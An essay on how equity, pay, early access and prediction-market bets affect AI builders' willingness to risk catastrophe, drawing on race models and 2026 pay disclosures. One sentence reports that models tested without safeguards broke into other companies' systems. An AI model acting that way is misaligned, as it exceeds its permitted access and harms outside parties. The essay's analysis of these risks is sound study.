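A share in a company with debt behaves like an option. The shareholders can keep the company by paying off the debt, or walk away if the company is worth less than the debt. Options become more valuable as the range of possible outcomes widens, because the holder keeps the gains from the best outcomes and someone else takes the losses from the worst.

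Lenders who expect the owner to gamble can partly protect themselves by lending on worse terms, which makes the owner pay for the expected risk. A patient in a hospital that loses power because of an AI system has no contract with the developer, and so no terms to adjust. That makes the incentive to gamble with other people's safety harder to correct than the incentive to gamble with lenders' money that Jensen and Meckling described. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies the same problem in the AI industry, where many potential harms fall on third parties and companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

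Employees' pay can also give them a reason to gamble, depending on its form. Suppose the share price is $100, and a hasty release has an even chance of moving it to $150 or $50. An option to buy at $100 is worth nothing if the employee exercises it today, but after the release it will be worth either $50 or nothing, an average of $25. A restricted stock unit is worth $100 before the release and an average of $100 afterwards, so its holder has no reason to want the gamble and, if she dislikes risk, some reason to oppose it. An early employee with an option to buy at $10 is in nearly the same position, because she also loses money if the price falls. Stock units that vest only when the company goes public are more like options, since they could end up worth nothing, and their holder may favour whatever makes going public more likely.

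A company's assets also limit how much it can lose in a lawsuit. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed people and firms that could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything she has. The paper's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

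In his model, a person chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as she spends more. If an accident would cause a loss of L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Someone whose assets, y, are less than L, and who cares about her average outcome, minimises x + p(x)y instead, so she takes too little care. If y is small enough, she takes none.

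Even an AI company worth $1 trillion could have too little to lose to pay for worthwhile safety tests. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and $8 billion of extra testing would halve that chance, the testing prevents $50 billion of expected damage, far more than it costs. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes, the testing saves it only $5 billion and it skips the tests. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care pays nothing. If the extra tests count as proper care, running them removes the company's entire expected liability of $10 billion, so it runs them. Shavell found the same advantage for negligence in general, though it depends on courts being able to tell what proper care would have been.

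Shavell's result also means that a company can become more careful as it grows. With assets of only $100 million, the same developer would have almost nothing to lose and would not test under either rule. A rising share price therefore gives a company more reason to avoid ordinary disasters, though it also gives its staff more to gain from a release. It does not address the risk of a disaster far larger than the company, or influence employees who have already sold their shares.

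An employee who can sell her shares soon after a release can collect the gains and avoid the later harm. Suppose shares trade at $100 and an insider knows from internal tests that a new model has a 40% chance of failing badly by the summer. Releasing it would raise the price to $130, and a failure would then cut it to $40. If she had to keep her shares until the autumn, they would be worth $94 on average, so she would rather hold the model back. If her lock-up ends in February, she can sell at $130 and leave the buyer with any losses in the summer.

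This works only if the buyer doesn't know about the tests. Investors who knew of the 40% chance would pay about $94 from the start, and the release would cost her money at once. Insider-trading law forbids her from selling on the basis of undisclosed results, but an employee who had scheduled the sale months earlier would still gain from the release. Selling shares wouldn't protect her from extinction, though she could spend the money before then.

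### When a rival will go ahead anyway

The models so far compare going ahead with staying put, and a rival makes even a short wait less attractive. An outsider should want the three-month delay that would cut the risk of a launch from 10% to about 7.4%, because her gain of 0.25 doesn't depend on which company succeeds. The insider with a total G of 1 should want it too if his shares keep their value, so in this example his stake makes no difference without competition. But if waiting would lose him more than about 7.5% of his private gain, which is a small loss for a company that comes second, he does better by launching today.

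Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the extreme case, in which somebody is certain to go ahead. His players are two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Each cares only about its average outcome. Deploying costs I, and the system is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V. If it isn't safe, both players suffer a loss of D. The player who deploys is the leader. The other is the follower, who receives a share S of the value if all goes well. Their average payoffs are

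Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the disaster has disappeared. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". A player who compared deploying with the alternative of nobody deploying would be more demanding, and would go ahead only if the leader's payoff were above zero:

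V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

When V lies between these two thresholds, each player deploys although it expects to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose, for example, that deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster costs each player 200, and the follower gets none of the system's value. A player then prefers to lead once the system is worth more than 12.5, although deployment doesn't pay for itself until the system is worth 62.5. At a value of 30, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower 40. If the disaster becomes twice as costly, the expected losses rise to 66 and 80. Leading is still better by 14, but the system would now have to be worth 112.5 to justify deployment. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region without slowing the race.

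Tan assumes that the winner takes almost all the value, which makes the incentive to rush as strong as possible. If the two players shared the value equally, neither would have any reason to go first. But giving the follower a modest share wouldn't be enough. With the numbers above, the suicide region disappears only when that share reaches about 44%.

D drops out whatever S is, so the cancellation holds however the players divide the prize. But it depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. Tan defends this by saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which a rival's acceleration is the default. Even so, the result is fragile. If there is a real chance that the rival would hold back too, so that nobody deploys and nobody loses anything, a worse disaster deters the players again. In the example, waiting becomes the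 better choice once that chance is above 35%, or above 17.5% if the disaster is twice as bad.

Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightened everyone, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules or a different division of the prize. This conclusion follows if the players respond only by raising their estimate of D. If the shock also made each player think the other might stop, it could slow the race without new rules.

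D also returns to the calculation if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts the probability of safety at 80% for its own system and 70% for the rival's, it expects deploying first to prevent a 10-point increase in the chance of disaster, which is worth another 20 in the example. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the players who most fear AI and least trust their rivals have the most reason to hurry. A player can honestly believe its system is safer without having a personal stake. But a builder with shares in his company has a motive to overrate the safety of its system, and in this model even a small exaggeration has a large effect when the potential disaster is large.

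### When rivals might hold back

Players in Tan's model can't prevent deployment by being cautious. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries can avoid added danger if both are cautious. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one wins with probability x, which is less than a half.

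Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one. If its rival is cautious, a country gets 60 on average by being cautious too. By accelerating, it gets 84 minus c. It therefore accelerates if c is 10 and stays cautious if c is 30. In general, accelerating against a cautious rival pays only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

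When this holds, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. Otherwise, mutual caution is stable because neither country gains by abandoning it.

Mutual acceleration also remains stable. If the rival is already accelerating, caution is worth 36 − c and acceleration 60 − c. The country bears the danger either way, so c doesn't affect its choice, just as D doesn't in Tan's model. Tan's result therefore applies when a player is sure that its rival is racing, while Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival that isn't. They conclude that a shared belief in the danger isn't enough to produce restraint, because each country must also be able to verify the other's restraint.

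Although the players are countries, the same condition shows where a builder's stake could matter, because a personal stake increases the difference between winning and coming second. With c at 30, the countries in the example can sustain caution. If first place were worth 130 instead of 100 and the danger stayed the same, acceleration against a cautious rival would bring 78 and caution only 75, and the agreement would break down.

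In Abraham and colleagues' main game, companies choose their pace only once. Real companies can watch one another and change speed, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that do this continuously in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The leading firm can pause until safety research or its rival catches up.

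The outcome then depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing its behaviour. Instead, it is an equilibrium for firms to race when behind and pause when dangerously far ahead. At intermediate levels, either pattern can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Tan concludes nearly the opposite, that the size of the disaster is irrelevant. The results differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm can change what its rival does by slowing down.

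Their formulas also give the level of risk above which restraint is more profitable than racing. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. Slowing to the pace of safety would then reduce their annual growth by 5 percentage points. If racing carried a constant annual risk of disaster above 5%, both firms would earn more on average by slowing down together.

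In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only profits in a disaster. The people who run real companies would also lose their lives in the worst cases, which should make restraint easier to sustain. Equity makes restraint harder if it rewards an executive for being ahead and pays out before the danger arrives. Secrecy also makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking an informal truce becomes more tempting.

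### What a stake adds once there is a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which the stake can be varied directly. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but it covers anything that makes a rival's success worth less than one's own, including shares in one's own company.

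Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how skilled any team is. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, at

s = μ / (e × n)

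or at full safety if that number is more than 1.

The insider from the start of this section values his own company's success at 2 and a rival's at 1.25, because his shares pay only if his company wins. After rescaling, his e is 0.75/2, or 0.375. If three teams led by people like him race, and the largest possible advantage in skill is worth half as much as abandoning all precautions (μ = 0.5), they choose a safety level of 0.44 and the chance of disaster is 56%. That chance would be 28% if their private gains were half as large, and zero if they didn't care who won.

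In this model, personal stakes matter a great deal, because companies race only to the extent that people care who wins. But equity is only one reason to care. Leaders without it might still distrust their rivals or want their country to be first, which would keep e above zero. The calculation also assumes that everyone's stakes fall at once. If only one company reduced its stakes, the others would still have reason to skimp on safety.

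Armstrong and colleagues also found that information usually makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows how skilled both are. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about openness because their firms can slow down in response to what they see, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once.

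Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of a company's haste comes from competition. The model covers three AI companies in the period between the first AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research and the first that surpasses human experts in every field. When the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. These figures describe a scenario that Gan took partly from the forecasting group AI Futures Project and are not estimates of the real risk.

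A company in the model might hurry because it wants profits sooner, bears only part of the danger its speed creates, or wants to beat its rivals to the prize. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative danger by 8.3 percentage points on Gan's scale. Impatience and the shared danger together would lead a company to accept only 0.75 points more danger to save a month, and Gan attributes the rest of the 8.3 points to competition. Competition's share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule depends on the order in which the causes are removed, but it averages 65% over both orders. The share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

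Personal stakes could still matter despite this result. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of competition to produce that share. Any other reason for haste, such as an executive's hope of a fortune or an overly optimistic view of the risk, would therefore appear in the model as competition. The prize in the model is also a company's commercial stake, and equity is one of the main ways that a company's prize becomes personal.

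Competition can make a personal stake redundant when a rival is certain to deploy. In the example from Tan's model, a player deploys once the system is worth 12.5 to it. A personal stake that doubles the system's value therefore leads to deployment if the system was worth 10 without the stake, but changes nothing if it was worth 30. In a fierce enough race, taking away one executive's shares might not change his decision.

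A personal stake has more influence when restraint is possible but uncertain. In Tan's example, a player should wait if the chance that its rival would also wait is above 35%. Nobody can observe that chance directly, and an executive who stands to make a fortune by winning has a reason to estimate it at 20% when the evidence points to 50%. He would then sincerely say that competition had forced him to go ahead.

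## What pay and share disclosures show

How strongly equity could sway a builder depends on how much she owns and when she can sell it. Private companies rarely publish either. Anthropic had to publish a lot, because companies that list shares in the United States must disclose what their most senior executives earn and own. Its listing on 19 November 2026 also gave everyone's holdings a daily market price.

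### Anthropic's co-founders

Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and they own almost equal parts of it. Each has between 231.8 million and 244.2 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has slightly fewer shares than Chris Olah, who leads research into what happens inside AI models.

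The table shows what Amodei's 240.6 million shares were worth at different prices. The latest price comes from Moadel's *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (2026), and the late-November low comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of Amodei's holding |
|---|---|---|
| May to June, last private funding round | $58.90 | $14.2 billion |
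| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $20.0 billion |
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 | $23.4 billion |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | $17.8 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $25.6 billion |
| 7 December, close | $115.68 | $27.8 billion |

The private price is only a rough guide because those investors bought stock with extra rights. Even so, Amodei gained about $10 billion on paper in roughly two weeks. With swings that large, he would struggle to tell how much money a three-month delay to a model had cost him.

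Dario Amodei's salary matters little compared with his shares in Anthropic. Gerut (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that he and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, each earned $654,167 in 2025 and got a raise to $1.4 million in July 2026. A one-cent fall in the share price lowers the value of his shares by $2.4 million, more than a year's pay.

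The siblings also receive new equity every year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave each of them about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units, and in July another 537,000 units. The units vest quarterly over several years, as long as the Amodeis stay. At the 7 December price they are worth about $340 million to each sibling, but add only about 1% to what each already owns. Any effect on the Amodeis' decisions from a wish to protect their wealth would therefore come mostly from wealth they would keep if they resigned.

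Accounts of their total pay for 2025 differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, gives $18 million for him and $16.4 million for her, citing Reuters journalists who saw the filing before its release. Gerut, using the public version, puts the stock and options at about $13 million, which leaves part of those totals unexplained. The bigger problem is that pay tables value an award when the company makes it. Gerut calculated that the same $13 million award would be worth about $330 million if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, or roughly $118 a share, which is close to the December price.

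Anthropic's co-founders have sold very little of their stock. The company named all seven as possible sellers in its October filing, but existing shareholders as a group sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026), worth just under $2 billion. Even if the co-founders had sold all of those shares, they would have sold 1.4% of their combined holdings. They have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, though the pledges aren't legally binding.

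### Anthropic's staff

When it listed, Anthropic had granted options on 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units covering another 1.03 billion. At the offer price these were worth $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At the 7 December price they were worth $324 billion, or $61 million per employee.

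That average is a poor guide to what any one employee has. Staff must pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, which takes $5 billion off the total. A much larger part, $85 billion, is in stock units, none of which had met its length-of-service condition on the day of the listing, so people who leave early could lose them. Without the units and the exercise costs, the average drops to about $27 million before tax.

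Inequality among employees probably distorts the average more than either. Companies normally set an option's exercise price at the value of a share on the day they grant the option. An average exercise price of $2.91 therefore suggests that a large part of the options dates from when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its current value, and early employees would hold most of those. Anthropic hasn't published how it divided the awards. If 500 early employees held 70% of them, they would have about $325 million each at the offer price, while the other 4,800 would average $14.5 million. Some early employees are richer still, because the calculation leaves out shares they already own outright.

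Even $14.5 million in equity equals about 40 years of base pay for a staff software engineer at Anthropic, a job Fortune (2026) found advertised in August at $320,000 to $405,000. But a typical holding gives less incentive to gamble than the average one. Under logarithmic utility, the acceptable-risk threshold is 39% for a recent hire whose wealth would rise from $1 million to $44 million, and 23% if it would rise only to $6 million.

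Some of this wealth may already be cash. MarketWatch reported that staff and other insiders apart from the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Those shares were worth $26 billion at the offer price. Nobody outside the company knows how many they sold.

Reuters reported in July, citing the technology publication The Information, that Anthropic had discussed requiring all staff to sell shares on schedules fixed in advance. Such schedules would stop an employee from rushing to sell after a bad test result, but she could still profit from a sale she had already planned.

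### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, using figures from the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, which is 29 times as large, because OpenAI's covers one year of awards at the company's own valuation, while Anthropic's covers all the unexercised options and unvested units staff have built up, at a market price.

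The better comparison is with other technology companies just before they listed, and OpenAI's average pay is far higher than at any of them. TechSpot, drawing on the same Journal reporting, puts OpenAI's average at 34 times the typical level at 18 large companies over the past 25 years, which implies a typical level of about $44,000. Google's average in 2003 was a seventh of OpenAI's, after adjusting for inflation. OpenAI was also on course to spend 46% of its 2025 revenue on this kind of pay, compared with 15% at Google and 6% at Facebook before they listed.

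OpenAI has also stopped making new staff wait six months before any equity vests. An employee who finds something alarming in her fourth month should now be able to resign and keep what has vested, whereas Coxon left Anthropic at that point with none of its equity. The change also gives new staff a reason to care about the share price almost from the day they arrive.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly owns none of the company. Fore reports that his 2024 salary was $76,001 and that Forbes estimated his fortune at $3.1 billion, partly from investments in the payments company Stripe, the website Reddit and the nuclear fusion developer Helion. In October 2026 he was still explaining why he had no equity. He told Vanity Fair that if OpenAI's share price dropped, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*).

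Altman's outside investments could still give him a stake in how fast AI grows. A fusion company, for instance, would benefit if data centres needed much more electricity. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected a listing to bring closer scrutiny of possible conflicts between his portfolio and his job. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June (AP, 2026), but did so confidentially, without publishing anything like Anthropic's tables. If Altman is as willing as other leaders to take risks, direct ownership of OpenAI can't be the reason, though influence, status or his other investments could be.

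The available figures for Google DeepMind cover its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, received $10.9 million in 2025, most of it spent on his personal security. Stanciuc notes that his pay was $213.9 million by another official measure, which includes changes in the value of unvested stock. DeepMind staff who are paid in Alphabet stock own part of a company that also makes money from advertising and cloud computing. A delay in releasing a model should therefore affect their wealth less than it would at a company that sells little except AI.

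The best-known figures for Meta's pay are offers, which may be much larger than what recruits eventually receive. According to TechSpot, Mark Zuckerberg offered senior AI researchers and executives hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few offers went as high as $1 billion. More than 20 OpenAI employees left for Meta, and OpenAI responded with one-off retention bonuses, some worth millions. Researchers with an offer like Meta's lose less money if they leave an AI company over safety, because the competitor will replace their unvested equity. This only helps those willing to join another AI company.

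### Musk's awards from SpaceX

Most equity gains value whenever the share price rises, but Elon Musk's awards from SpaceX, the rocket company that merged with his AI developer xAI, pay out only if the company meets very ambitious targets. In January 2026 its board granted him 1 billion restricted shares in 15 equal parts. For him to receive them all, SpaceX must reach a market value of $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). None of the shares vest without the colony, but there is no deadline.

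Musk's second award, of 300 million shares, also has market-value targets. Its other condition is data centres in space that would use 100 terawatts of power, which Wang and Saini equate to the output of 100,000 one-gigawatt nuclear reactors.

An award with a distant target can make gambling attractive. Suppose the Mars colony existed and SpaceX was worth $5 trillion. Musk could keep it there or take a gamble that was equally likely to raise its value to $7.5 trillion or cut it to $2.5 trillion. The shares he already owned would be worth the same on average either way. But any part of the award that vested only at $7.5 trillion would be worth nothing if he played safe, while the gamble would give him an even chance of earning it.

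In practice, the SpaceX shares Musk already owns probably matter more. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated that he held roughly 5 billion shares, worth about $700 billion if SpaceX listed at the expected $1.75 trillion. It valued the full Mars award at $600 billion or more. Growth from $1.75 trillion to $7.5 trillion would add about $2.3 trillion to his existing stake, nearly four times as much as the award. A city on Mars is also too far off to have much effect on a decision about releasing an AI model next month. The data-centre award is more closely connected to AI because it rewards an enormous increase in computing power. Its published conditions don't mention the safety of the systems that would use that power.

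### How a delay, a pause or a disaster affects each form of pay

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100. Launching a model on time would raise the price to $130. Delaying the launch for a year would cut the price to $80, and pausing all new development indefinitely would cut it to $40. If the company launched on time and a disaster followed, the price would collapse. The table shows what one unit of each form of pay would be worth to someone who cashed it in at the new price.

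| Form of pay | Launch on time | Year's delay | Open-ended pause | Disaster after the holder sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash salary | No change | No change | No change while the company can pay | Keeps past pay, may lose the job |
| Share | $130 | $80 | $40 | Keeps $130 |
| Old option to buy at $3 | $127 | $77 | $37 | Keeps $127 |
| New option to buy at $100 | $30 | Nothing | Nothing | Keeps $30 |
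| Restricted stock unit | $130 once it vests | $80 once it vests | $40 once it vests | Keeps $130 for units already sold, loses on the rest |
| Award that vests only at $130 | $130 | Nothing | Nothing | Keeps $130 |

A year's delay does most harm to people with new options or target-based awards, who get nothing unless the price recovers. If the launch eventually takes the price to $130 anyway, someone with a ten-year option can wait for it, but an employee who must sell this winter to buy a house loses money. Most of Anthropic's existing options resemble the old option in the table. Their average exercise price is $2.91, so they rise and fall almost exactly as shares do and give staff little of the extra incentive to take risks that a new option can create.

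A 20% fall at Anthropic, like the one in the example, would cost Dario Amodei about $5.6 billion on paper and reduce the average staff award by $12 million. But the company has accepted some delay. EconoTimes reported that safeguards against model theft held up the training of its most advanced systems by more than a month. Those safeguards also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, so the delay is weaker evidence of restraint than a delay purely for the public's benefit would be.

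The Amodeis' stock units began to vest only once Anthropic went public, so a delay that postponed the listing would also have postponed their vesting. That incentive to avoid delays ended with the listing on 19 November. The remaining incentives are the share price and the requirement to stay at the company.

Even staff paid only in cash could eventually lose their jobs in an open-ended pause. Paying 5,300 people $400,000 each would cost about $2.1 billion a year. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to business partners, enough to pay such salaries for more than 50 years. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and it would struggle to meet those if it stopped releasing better models.

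An employee who sold all their shares on the first day of trading has no money at risk if a model released next spring shuts down hospitals. The co-founders still have at least 98% of their shares, so they would bear almost the full loss in the market and have a stronger financial reason than recent sellers to prevent such a disaster. Employees with restricted stock units fall in between, because vesting over several years keeps part of their pay exposed to problems that take time to appear.

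### What the disclosures leave out

Anthropic's pay tables include only two of the seven co-founders, because the company counts only the Amodeis as executive officers. Lichtenberg notes that the ownership table omits Benjamin Mann, who has worked there since the beginning and is often called a co-founder. Such tables also leave out most wealth held elsewhere. Nobody could have learned from Anthropic's prospectus that its researcher Coxon held equity in OpenAI, or from OpenAI's payroll how much Altman might gain from fusion power.

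Share counts can also overstate how much a person would lose if the price fell. An employee with $10 million in shares could buy a contract that pays her if the price falls below $80. She would keep the gains from a successful launch and pass most of the losses to the seller of the contract, so her shares would act more like an option. She could also bet against the shares of other AI companies. Many employers restrict such hedges, but the figures for Anthropic's staff give only total awards and don't show who has hedged.

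A founder's intentions for his shares are also private. If he holds 240 million shares, he might want to give them away, live on them, or keep them for the influence they bring, and each aim gives him a different reason to care about the price. A founder who wants influence might refuse to sell even if he expected the price to fall.

The co-founders' holdings differ by only about 5%, so a disagreement among them over whether to release a model could hardly come from the size of their stakes. For the same reason, researchers can't learn much about the effect of equity by comparing the co-founders. Staff holdings vary far more, and Anthropic knows what each employee owns. If it also recorded what each one advised before a release, it could check whether those with the most to lose from a delay were less likely to recommend one.

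## Who uses the strongest systems first

Anthropic's filing made its employees' shares easy to value, but it didn't include a value for their early access to models. Builders already have better assistants than the public for weeks or months at a time. It is much less certain that they would also get new medicines first, and they would need a far bigger lead than any on record to gain power over everyone who lacks the system.

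### Models in use before release

AI companies run their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues. The companies spend some of that time on safety tests, but staff also use the models for their own work.

The case with the clearest dates is Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and decided not to release it generally. About 50 organisations got it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important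 software. In June the company extended the programme to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered the company's foreign employees, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), so even a job at Anthropic doesn't guarantee access.

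OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a shorter documented gap before release. On 1 August the company announced that the unreleased model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026). OpenAI released it on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). 9to5Google reported that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying users were due to follow within days. OpenAI says only that its staff had Astra "weeks before launch".

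| Model | Earliest date inside the company | First use outside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of the main phase of training | Public release in March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use from 24 February 2026 | About 50 organisations, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5, same class as Mythos Preview | Staff use of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 | Public release on 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
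| GPT-6 Astra | Mathematical results announced on 1 August 2026 | Selected organisations, 3 September 2026 | At least 33 days |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | In the company's August 2026 risk report | None planned | Open-ended |

The GPT-4 figure comes from Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. It overstates the useful lead, because a model needs more training after that phase to become a good assistant.

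Anthropic intends to keep Model 2 for internal use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. On a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On a broader index of capabilities, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of normal progress. Anthropic's staff may therefore have a large advantage in AI research but a small one in other work.

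Early access also lets a company's staff publish results that outsiders could not match. In 2025 OpenAI reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition with a model it did not plan to release for months, according to Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Another unreleased OpenAI model probably solved at least five of ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. A few weeks of early access can be enough for a researcher who cares about status to get her name on a famous result.

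Insiders can also have a better version after release. At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests, and the cybersecurity requests it flagged, to a weaker model. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models often run without such safeguards inside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that, during tests, models running without their usual safeguards had broken into the systems of other companies, which had none of the benefits of early access.

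### Would builders get new medicines first?

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold and found strong candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted. But a promising molecule still has to go through laboratory tests, human trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing. If design takes two years and these later steps take eight, designing ten times faster shortens the whole process only from ten years to 8.2. The designers would still have to wait eight years for the drug after designing it, as would everyone else.

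An AI builder could try to get a treatment before it goes on sale. To join a trial, she would need to have the disease being studied, and she might get a placebo. She could take an untested drug, but most drugs that enter human trials fail. Once a treatment is on sale, money matters more than a job at an AI company. A builder with valuable equity could afford an expensive treatment early, but so could other rich people.

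Medical advice is a more plausible benefit. An employee with a rare cancer could ask an unreleased model to compare her scans with the latest research, months before her doctor could use it. That might save her life if her doctors have missed a suitable existing treatment.

Priority access to treatments would have to last a long time to make builders much more tolerant of risk. Bostrom's discounted now-or-never threshold is 44% for someone with 40 years left who gets the treatments as soon as the launch succeeds. It falls to 43% if she has to wait a year and to 31% if she has to wait ten. A builder who expects treatment a year before the public therefore has almost the same reason to gamble as an outsider. A decade of priority would separate their thresholds by 13 percentage points, but using a model a few weeks early is little reason to expect treatment a decade early.

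Early access to AI would be more closely linked to early access to medicine if a future system were so reliable that its builders trusted its treatments without trials. They would still need a laboratory willing to make those treatments.

### Trading on inside knowledge

Knowledge of a coming release can be worth money immediately. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on future events, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't disclose the employee's name or details of the trades.

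Other cases rest on suspicious timing. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Knibbs reported in *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket* that Unusual Whales, a service that tracks trades, had flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events. A flagged trade could come from an employee, an employee's friend, or a stranger who guessed well.

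The known sums are tiny by the industry's standards. The four accounts made about $3,300 each on average, while OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. But a bet on a release date directly rewards haste. If an employee has bet on a launch by Saturday and a worrying test result arrives on Thursday, a three-day delay would cost her the whole stake.

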